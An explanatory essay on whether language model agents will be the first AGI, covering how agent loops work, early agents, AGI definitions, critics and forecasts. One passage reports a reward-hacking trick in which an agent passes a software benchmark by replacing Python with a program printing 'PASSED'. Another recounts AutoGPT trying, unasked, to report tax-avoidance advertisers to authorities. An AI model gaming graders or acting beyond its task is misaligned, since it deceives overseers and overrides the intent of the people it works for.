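# Language model agents as a route to the first AGI

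## What a language model agent is, and what would count as the first AGI

A language model agent is a computer program that repeatedly calls a large language model, with tools and stored notes, to reach a goal. The model produces text, such as plans, reasoning and commands. Ordinary software around it, called the scaffold or harness, carries out the commands and returns the results to the model as text. Programs that repair other programs, fill in web forms or research a question online mostly work this way.

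Some researchers expect the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full breadth of human mental ability, to be a language model agent. In LessWrong's *Language model cognitive architecture*, Seth Herd describes the language model as a "cognitive engine" inside a larger goal-directed system, and thinks such systems are likely candidates for the first AGIs. These agents attract interest partly for safety reasons, because their goals and much of their reasoning are in ordinary language, which might make them easier to align than rival designs. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A highly capable system can still be misaligned, and its ability then makes it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

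### The language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far, P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁). Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "I went to the", where the next word might be "market" or "beach". *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole model as a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over possible replies, where both the prompt and the replies have a maximum length.

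Most of what a model knows comes from pretraining. Developers train the network to predict the next token across an enormous collection of web pages, books, code and dialogue, none of which needs to be labeled by hand, and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, to improve the predictions. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) describes the result as lossy compression: grammar, facts, common sense and simple procedures end up in the weights, where they stay fixed after training and are hard to audit or correct. A model with no other training only continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, it may well produce five more questions, as a page from an exam would.

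Later training changes how the model uses this store. Developers show it instructions paired with good responses, which teaches it to respond to instructions. They then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Models that go through enough of it on hard problems write out their working at length before they answer. For agents, Zhang and colleagues also describe training on records of whole tasks, in which each step includes a situation, an action and the observation that followed.

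Even so, language models are "stateless", as Sumers and colleagues put it, meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next. A chatbot seems to remember how a conversation began only because the software around it sends the transcript again with every message. Likewise, an agent's prompt has to include whatever the model needs to know about the job so far. Prompts have a maximum length, so on a long job some part of the system has to select what goes in.

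### One turn of the loop

Suppose a small company has a program that prints a monthly sales report, and the totals are wrong. (The example is invented, and real prompts are far longer.)

1. The goal. A user types: "The monthly report leaves out sales made on the last day. Find out why and fix it."
2. The prompt. The scaffold assembles a text for the model. It contains a standing instruction ("Give your reasoning, then one action"), a list of tools (`read_file`, `edit_file`, `run_tests`, `save_note`, `finish`), the user's goal, and any notes from earlier jobs. So far there are none.
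3. The written reasoning. The model's output begins: "Some part of the program must select sales by date. The file report.py is the likeliest place."
4. The chosen action. The same output ends with a command, `read_file("report.py")`. At this point the command is only a string of characters. The scaffold picks it out, matches it to a permitted tool and runs it.
5. The tool result. The contents of the file come back as text, including the line `if start <= sale.date < end:`.
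6. The stored note. The scaffold adds the reasoning, the command and the result to a running record of the job.
7. The next call. The scaffold builds a new prompt that includes the record and calls the model again. Now the output reads: "The sign < drops any sale dated on the last day. It should be <=." A command to edit that line follows.

The cycle then repeats. The edit returns "1 line changed", and the next command, `run_tests()`, returns "15 passed, 0 failed". Before the model produces `finish`, it might produce `save_note("In report.py, end means the last day itself, so date ranges must include it.")`. The scaffold writes that sentence to a file and adds it to the prompt the next time anyone gives the agent a job on this program. The network's weights don't change, so the agent keeps only this note from the experience.

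The loop is simple, but it can fail at many points. Zhang and colleagues note that in early agents, a command in the wrong format, a missing observation or one unrecovered error could derail an entire run.

### The parts of an agent

The usual vocabulary for these parts comes from Sumers and colleagues, who took it from older AI research on "cognitive architectures". From the 1970s onwards, researchers built these programs to imitate the organisation of the human mind, using rules that each paired a condition with an action. A standard simple example is a thermostat, which turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. Soar, the best-known of the larger systems, matched thousands of such rules against the contents of a working memory. These architectures lost popularity because people had to write the rules by hand and describe the world in formal logic.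 A language model avoids both requirements because it accepts any text and has learned from its training data what tends to follow what.

An agent in this scheme has memory, actions and a decision procedure. Working memory holds the goal, recent observations and intermediate conclusions that the agent is currently using. It is a data structure in the scaffold that persists between calls to the model, and the scaffold draws each prompt from part of it. Long-term memory comes in three forms, named after terms in psychology. Episodic memory stores past events, such as the full record of the report.py job. Semantic memory stores facts, such as the note about `end`. Procedural memory is know-how, held in both the model's weights and the scaffold's code. Sumers and colleagues warn that letting an agent write to its own procedural memory is much riskier than letting it save facts or events, because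 the changes can introduce bugs or allow the agent to subvert its designers' intentions.

External actions affect something outside the agent, such as a robot arm, a person in conversation, a website, or a file. Internal actions affect only the agent's memory. Retrieval copies something from long-term into working memory, reasoning reads working memory and writes new text back into it, and learning writes to long-term memory. Learning therefore covers everything from saving a sentence to retraining the model, which takes far more computation.

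The decision procedure is the top-level program that chooses the agent's next action. In the full version, the agent proposes several actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it. Many real agents do much less. In ReAct, an influential 2022 design, the model alternates between writing out its reasoning and proposing a single action, which the scaffold carries out without evaluating it first. ReAct has no long-term memory. Tree of Thoughts, from 2023, proposes, evaluates and selects. Generative Agents, a simulated town of language model agents from the same year, relied heavily on episodic and semantic memory.

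This classification doesn't measure how well an agent's components work, so an agent with a component labelled "episodic memory" may still remember poorly. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) explains that a "memory" component may be a checkpoint, an event log, a searchable store or a library of runnable skills, and that these behave quite differently when something goes wrong.

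### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

The first widely known agents appeared within days of each other in spring 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, a games developer in Edinburgh, put Auto-GPT online on 30 March, according to *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023). Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle who described himself as mainly an investor and not a software developer, released BabyAGI on 3 April. BabyAGI had about 100 lines of code, according to noze's *BabyAGI*. Both programs used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, which had not been specially trained to act as an agent.

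Nakajima modelled BabyAGI on his own to-do list. He told Fast Company Middle East that he starts each morning with the first item, adds tasks through the day and reorders the list at night. BabyAGI does the same with three kinds of prompt. The user supplies an objective, and the program keeps a list of tasks. It first prompts the model to carry out the task at the top, then to list any new tasks that follow from the result. With the third prompt, according to KDnuggets' *Baby AGI* (2023), it has the model put the whole list in order of priority, and then it returns to the top. The program stores results in a vector database, which files each text under a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that it can later find passages relevant to the current task.

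In Nakajima's original version, "carry out" meant only that the model wrote an answer. Kahn reports that the program did not act on its answers, but that other developers soon built versions that could act on the internet. Like the original, Auto-GPT and its many imitators ran GPT-4 through a chain of prompts and used a vector database for memory. People used them to research products, prepare for podcasts, and write and debug software. They could keep running, and adding to the user's OpenAI charges, until someone stopped them. Fowler (2023), in *Scaffolded LLMs*, repeats a story from Dan Neidle in which a user asked AutoGPT to find agents who were advertising tax avoidance schemes, and it also tried, without being asked, to report them to the UK tax authority.

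Those weeks produced almost no good evidence of how well any of this worked, mostly just videos that enthusiasts posted of their own successes. The two programs did show that the loop itself takes little effort or money to build, since an investor could build one and give it away.

### Three things that people call agents

The word "agent" now covers at least three designs, and arguments about agents often go wrong because people have different designs in mind.

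BabyAGI's scaffold is only a simple loop around a chat model. The model was trained to hold conversations and had no practice at pursuing a task over many steps.

Other developers have built elaborate architectures by hand. Liu and colleagues describe the Modular Agentic Planner, which uses six language model modules with separate roles: breaking down the task, proposing actions, checking for errors, predicting an action's result, evaluating that prediction, and coordinating the other modules. Its designers based these roles on theories of the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain most involved in planning. The planner does well on multi-step puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi.

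A third approach is to train the model itself to act over many steps and then run it in a simple loop. Liu and colleagues describe OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, as a halfway stage. Their notation represents these models with one module instead of the planner's six. Training on records of tool use extends the idea from reasoning to action. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, seems to take mainly this approach, because OpenAI designed it to carry out multistep tasks itself and credits its abilities to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

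The distinction matters for anyone trying to understand what an agent is doing. In the planner, an engineer can point to the module that checks for errors and read the prompt that defines its job. In a trained model, any habit of checking lies somewhere in the weights, and an observer sees only the text the model produces. Fan and Lan describe the agents of 2026 as increasingly defined by the software around the model, which handles stored state, scheduling and recovery from failure. A developer can combine the two designs by putting a heavily trained model inside such software. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the resulting ability comes from the training and how much from the scaffold.

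### What would count as AGI

When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). The company did not officially call the model AGI, but Brockman said he personally thought "we're there" (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term". He has a point, since whether Astra qualifies as AGI depends heavily on which published definition one uses.

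OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Published results don't settle whether GPT-6 Astra meets this definition. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows. These scores show that Astra can do useful work on a computer, but the tests cover a small sample of paid work, and the AutomationBench score is hard to reconcile with outperforming humans at most of it. Settling the question would require evidence from workplaces.

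*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores systems on ten broad abilities drawn from the psychology of intelligence testing, each weighted at 10 per cent, and counts 100 per cent as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information and retain it. A system that scores zero there can total at most 90 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to test the underlying abilities, because systems can pass broad tasks by compensating for a weakness. It is debatable whether an agent's saved notes count as memory or only compensate for the lack of it, and the answer could decide whether a 2026 agent qualifies as AGI.

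By a third standard, AGI arrived before Astra existed. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February comment in the journal *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), weighs the evidence in tiers, as people do when they judge one another. Johnson's summary for the University of California describes three tiers. The first is literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, which includes gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, revolutionary discovery, is more than general intelligence requires, since few humans reach it. The comment argues that frontier language models had already met the first two. If Chen and colleagues are right, the first AGI was a language model, which largely settles whether an agent will get there first.

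*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a preprint by Aguilera Briones (2026), tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The result again depends on which family of definitions is used. The claim passes under definitions based on performance, fails under those based on a psychological profile or the speed of learning new skills, and remains undecided under those based on economic value. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so this is more an illustration than a finding.

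The same model can also pass a test or fall short depending on its scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts an AI system into an unfamiliar game with no instructions and tests whether it can work out the rules and the aim. Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard set-up, which removes the model's reasoning after every move. With the same weights, it scored 99.9 per cent in a set-up that let it keep that reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, does not regard even the higher score as proof of AGI, because the games are closed and rule-bound, unlike the world.

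From here on, AGI means a system that can do and learn nearly all the cognitive work people do. The system includes the scaffold, so an agent may qualify even if its model alone would not. The definition excludes manual labour, as Hendrycks and colleagues' does. It requires learning because people who do a job also get better at it over months and keep what they have learned, and this makes it stricter than the definition Chen and colleagues use. It is unclear whether Astra meets this definition, because its launch results mostly test whether it can do work, and working out a game within one session is only a small part of learning.

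## The argument that language model agents will reach AGI first

Seth Herd, a cognitive scientist who had spent about 20 years studying how the brain directs its own thinking, made the fullest case for this route in a 2023 essay, a few weeks after AutoGPT came out. The argument has five premises:

1. Language models already supply broad automatic thinking at about human level.
2. They lack only a short list of faculties, chiefly executive function, episodic memory, tools and senses.
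3. Developers can add these faculties.
4. Each added faculty makes the others more useful.
5. Experiments are cheap and commercial demand is strong, so this route will produce AGI before other routes do.

Herd wrote that language model agents "might well" become intelligent enough to be dangerous before other forms of AGI, and he asked readers to look for weak points in his argument.

### How the premises fit together

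Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Most adults complete the phrase "salt and ..." automatically but have to work out 17 times 24. Herd considered GPT-4 a "better-than-human System 1". It was quick and fluent on almost any subject, but it had no way to identify an important question and spend longer on it.

That ability is part of executive function, which means directing one's own thinking by holding a goal in mind, checking progress and changing approach. With a chatbot, the user does this work, deciding what to ask, judging whether the answer is good enough, and trying another prompt if it isn't. AutoGPT moved a crude version of those steps into software. It split the goal into subgoals, prompted the model to work on one, and then prompted it again to judge whether the attempt had succeeded. Herd thought improvements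 would be easy. For example, AutoGPT often got stuck in loops, so he suggested having the scaffold prompt the model to check whether its recent steps seemed repetitive.

Herd compared these agents to ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition from the same tradition as Soar. ACT-R has separate modules for functions such as memory, vision and movement, and researchers have proposed a brain region for each. Its central procedural module picks the next mental step by matching rules, much as Soar does. Researchers link this module to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. Herd had worked on a project that joined ACT-R to neural networks, but the network handled only vision. In an agent like AutoGPT, the language model replaces the rules in selecting the next step, and it also draws on its knowledge of language and the world.

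The comparison shows that the parts can fit together, but it is weak evidence that they work well. Researchers check ACT-R against human response times and errors, but nobody had checked AutoGPT's parts against comparable data.

In human episodic memory, a situation that partly matches an old one brings back the rest of it. AutoGPT similarly searched for stored passages relevant to its current task. For tools and senses, Herd pointed to HuggingGPT, a 2023 system in which ChatGPT chose among other AI models by reading their descriptions. Although it often failed, HuggingGPT could learn the right format for a command from between one and 40 examples, and could then have another model count the objects in a picture.

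The fourth premise is about how these faculties combine. Suppose an agent fails to order a hairbrush online. Executive function identifies which step went wrong. The agent can then search its memory for earlier orders on similar websites if the payment failed, or for cases where a hairbrush had another name if it couldn't find the product. Without the diagnosis, the search would return anything vaguely related to shopping. Herd also sketched how an agent might decide when to keep thinking. The agent estimates an option's reward, subtracts the risk and adds the time pressure. If the total is below 5, it predicts the outcome again and updates its estimates. If time pressure passes 10, it gives up and looks for a new plan. Herd admitted that this looked "insanely arbitrary" and left it to experiments to show whether it was useful. His evidence for the fourth premise came almost entirely from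 human psychology, and he described the memory systems in the new agents as largely untested.

Unlike training a new model, experiments of this kind were cheap, as BabyAGI had shown. Herd therefore expected individuals and small businesses to contribute alongside the large laboratories.

He acknowledged that calls to the best models are slow and expensive, which might delay the work or push developers towards designs that don't think in ordinary language. He thought it quite possible that larger models would supersede the approach. He also doubted that adding these faculties to the models of 2023 would be enough to produce a dangerous AGI. The argument therefore also assumes that language models themselves will keep improving.

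### Two related arguments

Leo Gao made that assumption explicit in 2020, when GPT-3 was new. Gao (2020), in *Building AGI Using Language Models*, starts from the way developers train these models. Training reduces the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Even a perfect predictor can't know which of several plausible words a writer will choose, so the loss has a floor. That floor is the entropy of text:

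H(X) = −Σ f(x) log f(x)

Here f(x) is the true probability of a piece of text x, and the sum runs over all possible texts. With logarithms to base 2, H is the average number of bits needed to specify one text.

A model can remove much of its loss by learning which words tend to follow which, and more by learning grammar, staying on topic and being logically consistent. In Gao's rough illustration, each of these four steps closes half of the remaining gap, so a sixteenth of the original gap is left after all four. To close that, the model has to learn how people behave and how the world works, so small improvements in loss can reflect large improvements in understanding.

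Gao also suggested a way to estimate how much a model needs to improve. If a person has to generate N samples to get a good one, and each is L tokens long, the model needs to improve by about log₂(N)/L bits per token to write that well every time. For one good sample in eight, each 300 tokens long, that is 3/300, or 0.01 bits per token.

Turning such a model into an agent requires a goal and a search procedure. Gao's example is an agent whose goal is to get paperclips. Software prompts the model for actions the agent could take next, then for their likely results, such as how many paperclips it would have after spending $100 on the cheapest ones on eBay. The software estimates the value of each first step by simulating many sequences of actions and averaging the results, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The agent's memory is stored as text, which the model summarises and prunes. Other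 modules convert images into text and the chosen action into code.

In this design the language model makes predictions and a separate algorithm uses them to select actions, whereas Herd's agents also rely on the model for much of the selection. Most current agents are closer to Herd's version. Gao acknowledged a weak point in his design, which was that nobody knew how close a model had to get to the lowest possible prediction error before it could predict the world well enough for planning.

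In 2023, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that a language model learns by imitating what people write, so it should improve quickly until it is roughly as good as human experts and then slow down. A reader objected that the training text also includes material such as the output of statistical software, which takes more than human ability to predict. Cotton-Barratt replied that he meant only that progress past human level would need other mechanisms, and named scaffolding and further training on particular tasks.

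He compared the models of the time to a large workforce of experts who are all slightly drunk and working from home. An hour's worth of typing by GPT-4 cost about $0.60, perhaps 5 per cent of the minimum wage in a rich country. But a model can do only a little new thinking for each token it produces. It may have memorised that 3 × 7 is 21, but it must work through the steps to find the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit one. Some kinds of human thought might also be missing altogether, in which case the list in the second premise is too short. He expected research and executive work to be the hardest to automate, and guessed that both would be fully automated in 5 to 15 years, though he allowed that another form of AI might overtake language models before then.

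### Chollet's objection and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, who created the widely used neural network toolkit Keras and co-founded ARC Prize, rejects the first premise. In 2024 he described language models as a big curve fitted to a very large dataset. On this view, they memorise examples and fill in the gaps between them. In Fast Company's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* (2026), he granted that they have more knowledge than people do but said they have "very low ability to recombine that knowledge" when given something new. He thinks more training of the same kind doesn't help, and *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) states that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

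If he is right, Herd's additions achieve much less. Memory can supply past cases and executive function can detect that a plan has failed, but some part of the system still has to work out what to do when no past case fits, which happens in most jobs.

Chollet designed a test of this ability in 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. A rule might be "fill every enclosed space with yellow". The puzzles require only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting, and inside and outside. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, released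 in March 2025, keeps the format but requires more steps of reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that people take about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

For five years the results favoured Chollet. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the research, reports that performance on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20 per cent until 2024, even though developers had made language models enormously larger. Performance then rose quickly. On ARC-AGI-2, scores rose from 3 per cent to above 90 per cent in little more than a year. The first figure comes from *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The second comes from Alberto's July 2026 newsletter, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, which gives scores above 90 per cent for both versions.

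| When | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner, a brute-force search through hand-written operations | about 20% | – | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| 2024 | Competition entry that retrained its network on each puzzle | 53.5% | – | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | – | 3% | Effective Altruism Forum post |
| 2025 | Competition winner, at $0.20 a puzzle | – | 24% | Chollet and colleagues |
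| Late 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at $0.81 a puzzle | – | 31% | Chollet and colleagues |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in a scaffold by the company Poetiq, at $31 a puzzle | – | 54% | Chollet and colleagues |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | over 90% | over 90% | Alberto |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because competition entries had to run on limited computing power. Even so, the scores show that a system built on a language model can solve a puzzle whose rule it has never seen. Chollet accepts this. In January 2025 he wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 takes more than memorised skill, though it reveals little about how close a system is to human intelligence.

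His objection now applies mainly to base models, which answer without reasoning at length first. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that the newest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, and it attributes the better scores of other models to reasoning before answering. This fits Herd's argument fairly well, because automatic thinking alone fails on new problems and a system that adds deliberate thinking can solve them. But Herd expected scaffolds to supply the deliberate thinking, and much of it came from training instead.

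It is less clear how much of the later improvement came from better reasoning. Chollet and colleagues believe that recent models have, in effect, practised for the test. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles with the colours shown only as numbers and never mentioned ARC, but the model's written reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's colour code. A developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The private puzzles would then look familiar even if nobody had leaked them. The colour code shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not that it had practised on this scale. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure the effect or tell whether it was deliberate.

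They also argue that reasoning models are reliable only where the model already knows the subject well and something can check its answers. They claim that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way, but that contrast is too sharp, because people also reason better about what they know. In the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, people have to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Most fail when the rule is about letters and numbers, but most succeed when a rule with the same logic is about who may drink alcohol. The difference between people and models may be one of degree, although a large difference would still matter to an employer.

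Some defenders of language models reply that an agent doesn't need to learn as efficiently as a person. If it works a hundred times faster at a thousandth of the cost, it can try many approaches where a person would try one. This works well when the agent can tell which attempt succeeded, as with a program that has good tests, but badly when it can't, as in deciding whether to close a factory.

A high ARC score also doesn't imply broad ability. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters, scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, with 76,000 parameters, scored 20 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 after training only on the puzzle it was solving. Neither can do ordinary language tasks such as writing an email. The puzzles test one ingredient of general intelligence. They don't test whether an agent can handle a new problem at work, where nobody has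 picked out the relevant information, or whether it will remember the solution a month later.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make a strong version of Chollet's objection even harder to defend. That March, he had said that models were "lost" in the benchmark's unfamiliar games. But he also said in the same interview that even a near-perfect score wouldn't show human-level ability, because the games take minutes to learn and people keep learning for decades. His remaining objection is therefore about how much a system can learn, and for how long.

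### Marcus and Karpathy

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of language models, has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, which are explicit descriptions of objects and rules that a program can manipulate. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published the day Astra came out, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive and found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra built such models while solving unfamiliar games. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is. He expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks and the best performance where answers are easy to check. He also complains that outsiders know little about how Astra works.

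Marcus also disputes the claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AGI has arrived, objecting that Huang offered neither evidence nor a definition. Astra meets one or two points of Marcus's own ten-point definition, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Marcus's complaint is fair, but a low score today doesn't show that a different kind of system will reach AGI first. Astra arguably strengthens the case for agents, because if a language model can write its own symbolic descriptions and reason with them, developers may not need a separate symbolic system to supply what Marcus thought was missing. That depends on the robustness he asks about, which closed puzzle games can't establish.

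Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, objects mainly to the schedule. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put AGI about a decade away. Part of his reasoning comes from self-driving cars, which performed convincingly in demonstrations long before anyone could deploy them widely. He said self-driving was still nowhere near finished, and that driverless cars rely on remote staff more than passengers realise. An agent that completes a task in a demonstration may likewise need years of work before a company can let it do the same task unsupervised.

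The analogy is limited because a software agent can often run a test, see the failure and try again, while a car can't retry a collision. But an agent that sends payments or deletes records is in much the same position as the car. Karpathy's interview also came almost a year before Astra, so his estimate may have changed. Even if it hasn't, it concerns when agents will be good enough. A decade of steady repairs to language model agents would delay AGI without contradicting Herd's conclusion that these agents will reach it first.

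### Whether this route would come first

The fifth premise depends on the progress of rival approaches as well as that of language model agents. Chollet thinks the industry has focused on the wrong approach. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, revisits his remark that OpenAI "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by leading the industry to concentrate on language models. If he is right, AGI will arrive later than it might have, but rival approaches have also lost funding and researchers. That makes language model agents more likely to reach AGI first, unless they cannot reach it at all.

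The low cost of experiments favours language model agents less than Herd suggested. Poetiq's scaffold supports his argument, since it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 percentage points without changing the model. But the Tiny Recursive Model was also cheap, and it belongs to a different line of research. Commercial demand favours agents more clearly. Companies already pay for agents that write software, which gives developers a reason to buy the expert knowledge and build the automatic checks that agents need for the next kind of work. A laboratory with a promising alternative has to raise money without comparable sales.

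Published forecasts help little here, because most give a date for AGI without specifying what kind of system it will be. In "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines", published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, the median expert on the Institute's AI panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. The Institute sets a demanding standard, requiring AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has also warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

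Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, expect AGI much sooner. On 26 July 2026, their combined estimate was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The two questions use different tests, and the second includes a physical task, assembling a model car, that the definition of AGI used here would not require. Neither question covers whether the system will be a language model agent. Much of the gap between 2032 and 2050 may come from different definitions and different respondents, so averaging the dates would make little sense.

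AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, builds its forecasts around language model agents. In their "Q1 2026 Timelines Update", Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague estimated that the length of the tasks these agents can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Anyone who forecasts AGI by extending this trend already assumes that it will come from language model agents, so the forecast can't be evidence that they will reach it first.

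In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked AI researchers whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and about three quarters thought it unlikely. This is evidence against the view that larger models alone will be enough. It is weaker evidence against the view of Herd, who also expects developers to add memory and executive function. A respondent could doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI and still expect the first AGI to be built around a language model.

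Timing indirectly affects which design is likely to reach AGI first. If AGI arrives by 2032, a rival design has about six years to catch up with language model agents, which already have most of the customers and computing power. If it arrives in 2050, researchers have more than two decades to find something better, so the agents' early lead is a much weaker reason to expect them to get there first.

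## How much of an agent's ability comes from its scaffold and how much from training

The safety arguments of 2023 were based on the assumption that an agent's goals and planning would be in prompts and code, outside the neural network, where a person could read and change them. Training a model to plan well by itself moves the planning into its weights. The prompt still contains a goal, but nobody can simply read the habits that determine how the agent pursues it.

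### Writing a planning routine and training one

Triframe is an example of a planning routine that people wrote by hand. It was built by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Before every action, Triframe calls the model once for advice on strategy, several times in parallel for possible actions, and several more times to rate those actions. It then executes the highest-rated action. An engineer who finds the ratings too generous can rewrite the rater's prompt.

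With reinforcement learning, the developer supplies tasks, a safe place to attempt them and a grader, but doesn't have to write down how to plan. For example, to repair the program that left the last day's sales out of its monthly report, the model makes eight attempts, each in a fresh copy of the program, through the usual loop of commands and results. The attempts differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. The grader then runs hidden tests on each copy and gives it 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't.

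Suppose two attempts pass. The average score is 0.25, so the successful attempts are 0.75 above average and the failed ones 0.25 below it. Training makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempts slightly more probable, and everything it wrote in the failed ones slightly less. In the basic version, each attempt moves the weights in this direction:

(R − b) Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | hₜ)

R is the attempt's score, and b is the average score on that task. aₜ is the text the model wrote at step t, and hₜ is everything in its prompt at that point. The term ∇ log P(aₜ | hₜ) is the change to the weights that would make that text more likely.

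Because (R − b) multiplies the whole sum, every step in an attempt gets the same credit. If a successful attempt included opening the wrong file, training strengthens that too. Over thousands of tasks, wasted steps should appear at least as often in failures as in successes, while useful habits, such as running the tests before finishing, should appear more often in successes. Learning from long jobs this way is slow because one number covers hundreds of steps. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the weights don't change, so developers need tasks that the model sometimes gets right.

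They also need a grader that is hard to fool. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the original grading of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. A scripted agent could get full marks without editing any source code, by replacing the computer's Python program with one that printed "PASSED". Training with such a grader would reinforce this trick as much as an honest repair, which is a problem for the model's goals as well as its skills.

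A trained habit can be more flexible than Triframe. The model can plan at length for a difficult step and skip planning for an easy one, even in situations no programmer thought of. But an engineer who dislikes how it plans can't rewrite a rater's prompt, as they could in Triframe. They can add instructions, which may not work, or change the tasks or the grader and retrain the model.

### From AutoGPT to coding agents

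Developers tried the hand-written approach first, and it disappointed them. In a 2024 discussion of Chollet's objection, Herd wrote that he kept expecting useful agents to appear, but none had. He concluded that building them was harder, or less useful, than it first seemed.

Unreliability was one likely cause. If a job takes 50 steps and an agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it completes the job about 8 per cent of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). At 99 per cent per step it succeeds about 61 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent about 95 per cent. This assumes that a single mistake ruins the job. An agent that can notice and repair its mistakes will do better, but researchers from DeepMind and academia reported in October 2023 that language models couldn't yet correct their own reasoning. Herd thought that many earlier reports of success came from tests that had, in effect,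 allowed several guesses. AutoGPT relied on the model to judge its own work, so the model's difficulty in correcting itself affected a central part of the design.

Herd still thought that slightly better models might make scaffolds work, but he was more worried that scaffolds wouldn't work quickly and easily enough to become the dominant approach. If developers instead built planning and reasoning into the model by reinforcement learning, he wrote, many of the advantages of language model agents would disappear, and several strong reasons to expect alignment to fail would return. He suggested that alignment researchers should help make scaffolded reasoning work, though he admitted this was radical. Another participant replied that he would need to be far more confident that such systems were easy to align before agreeing, because extra time before AGI seemed more clearly valuable.

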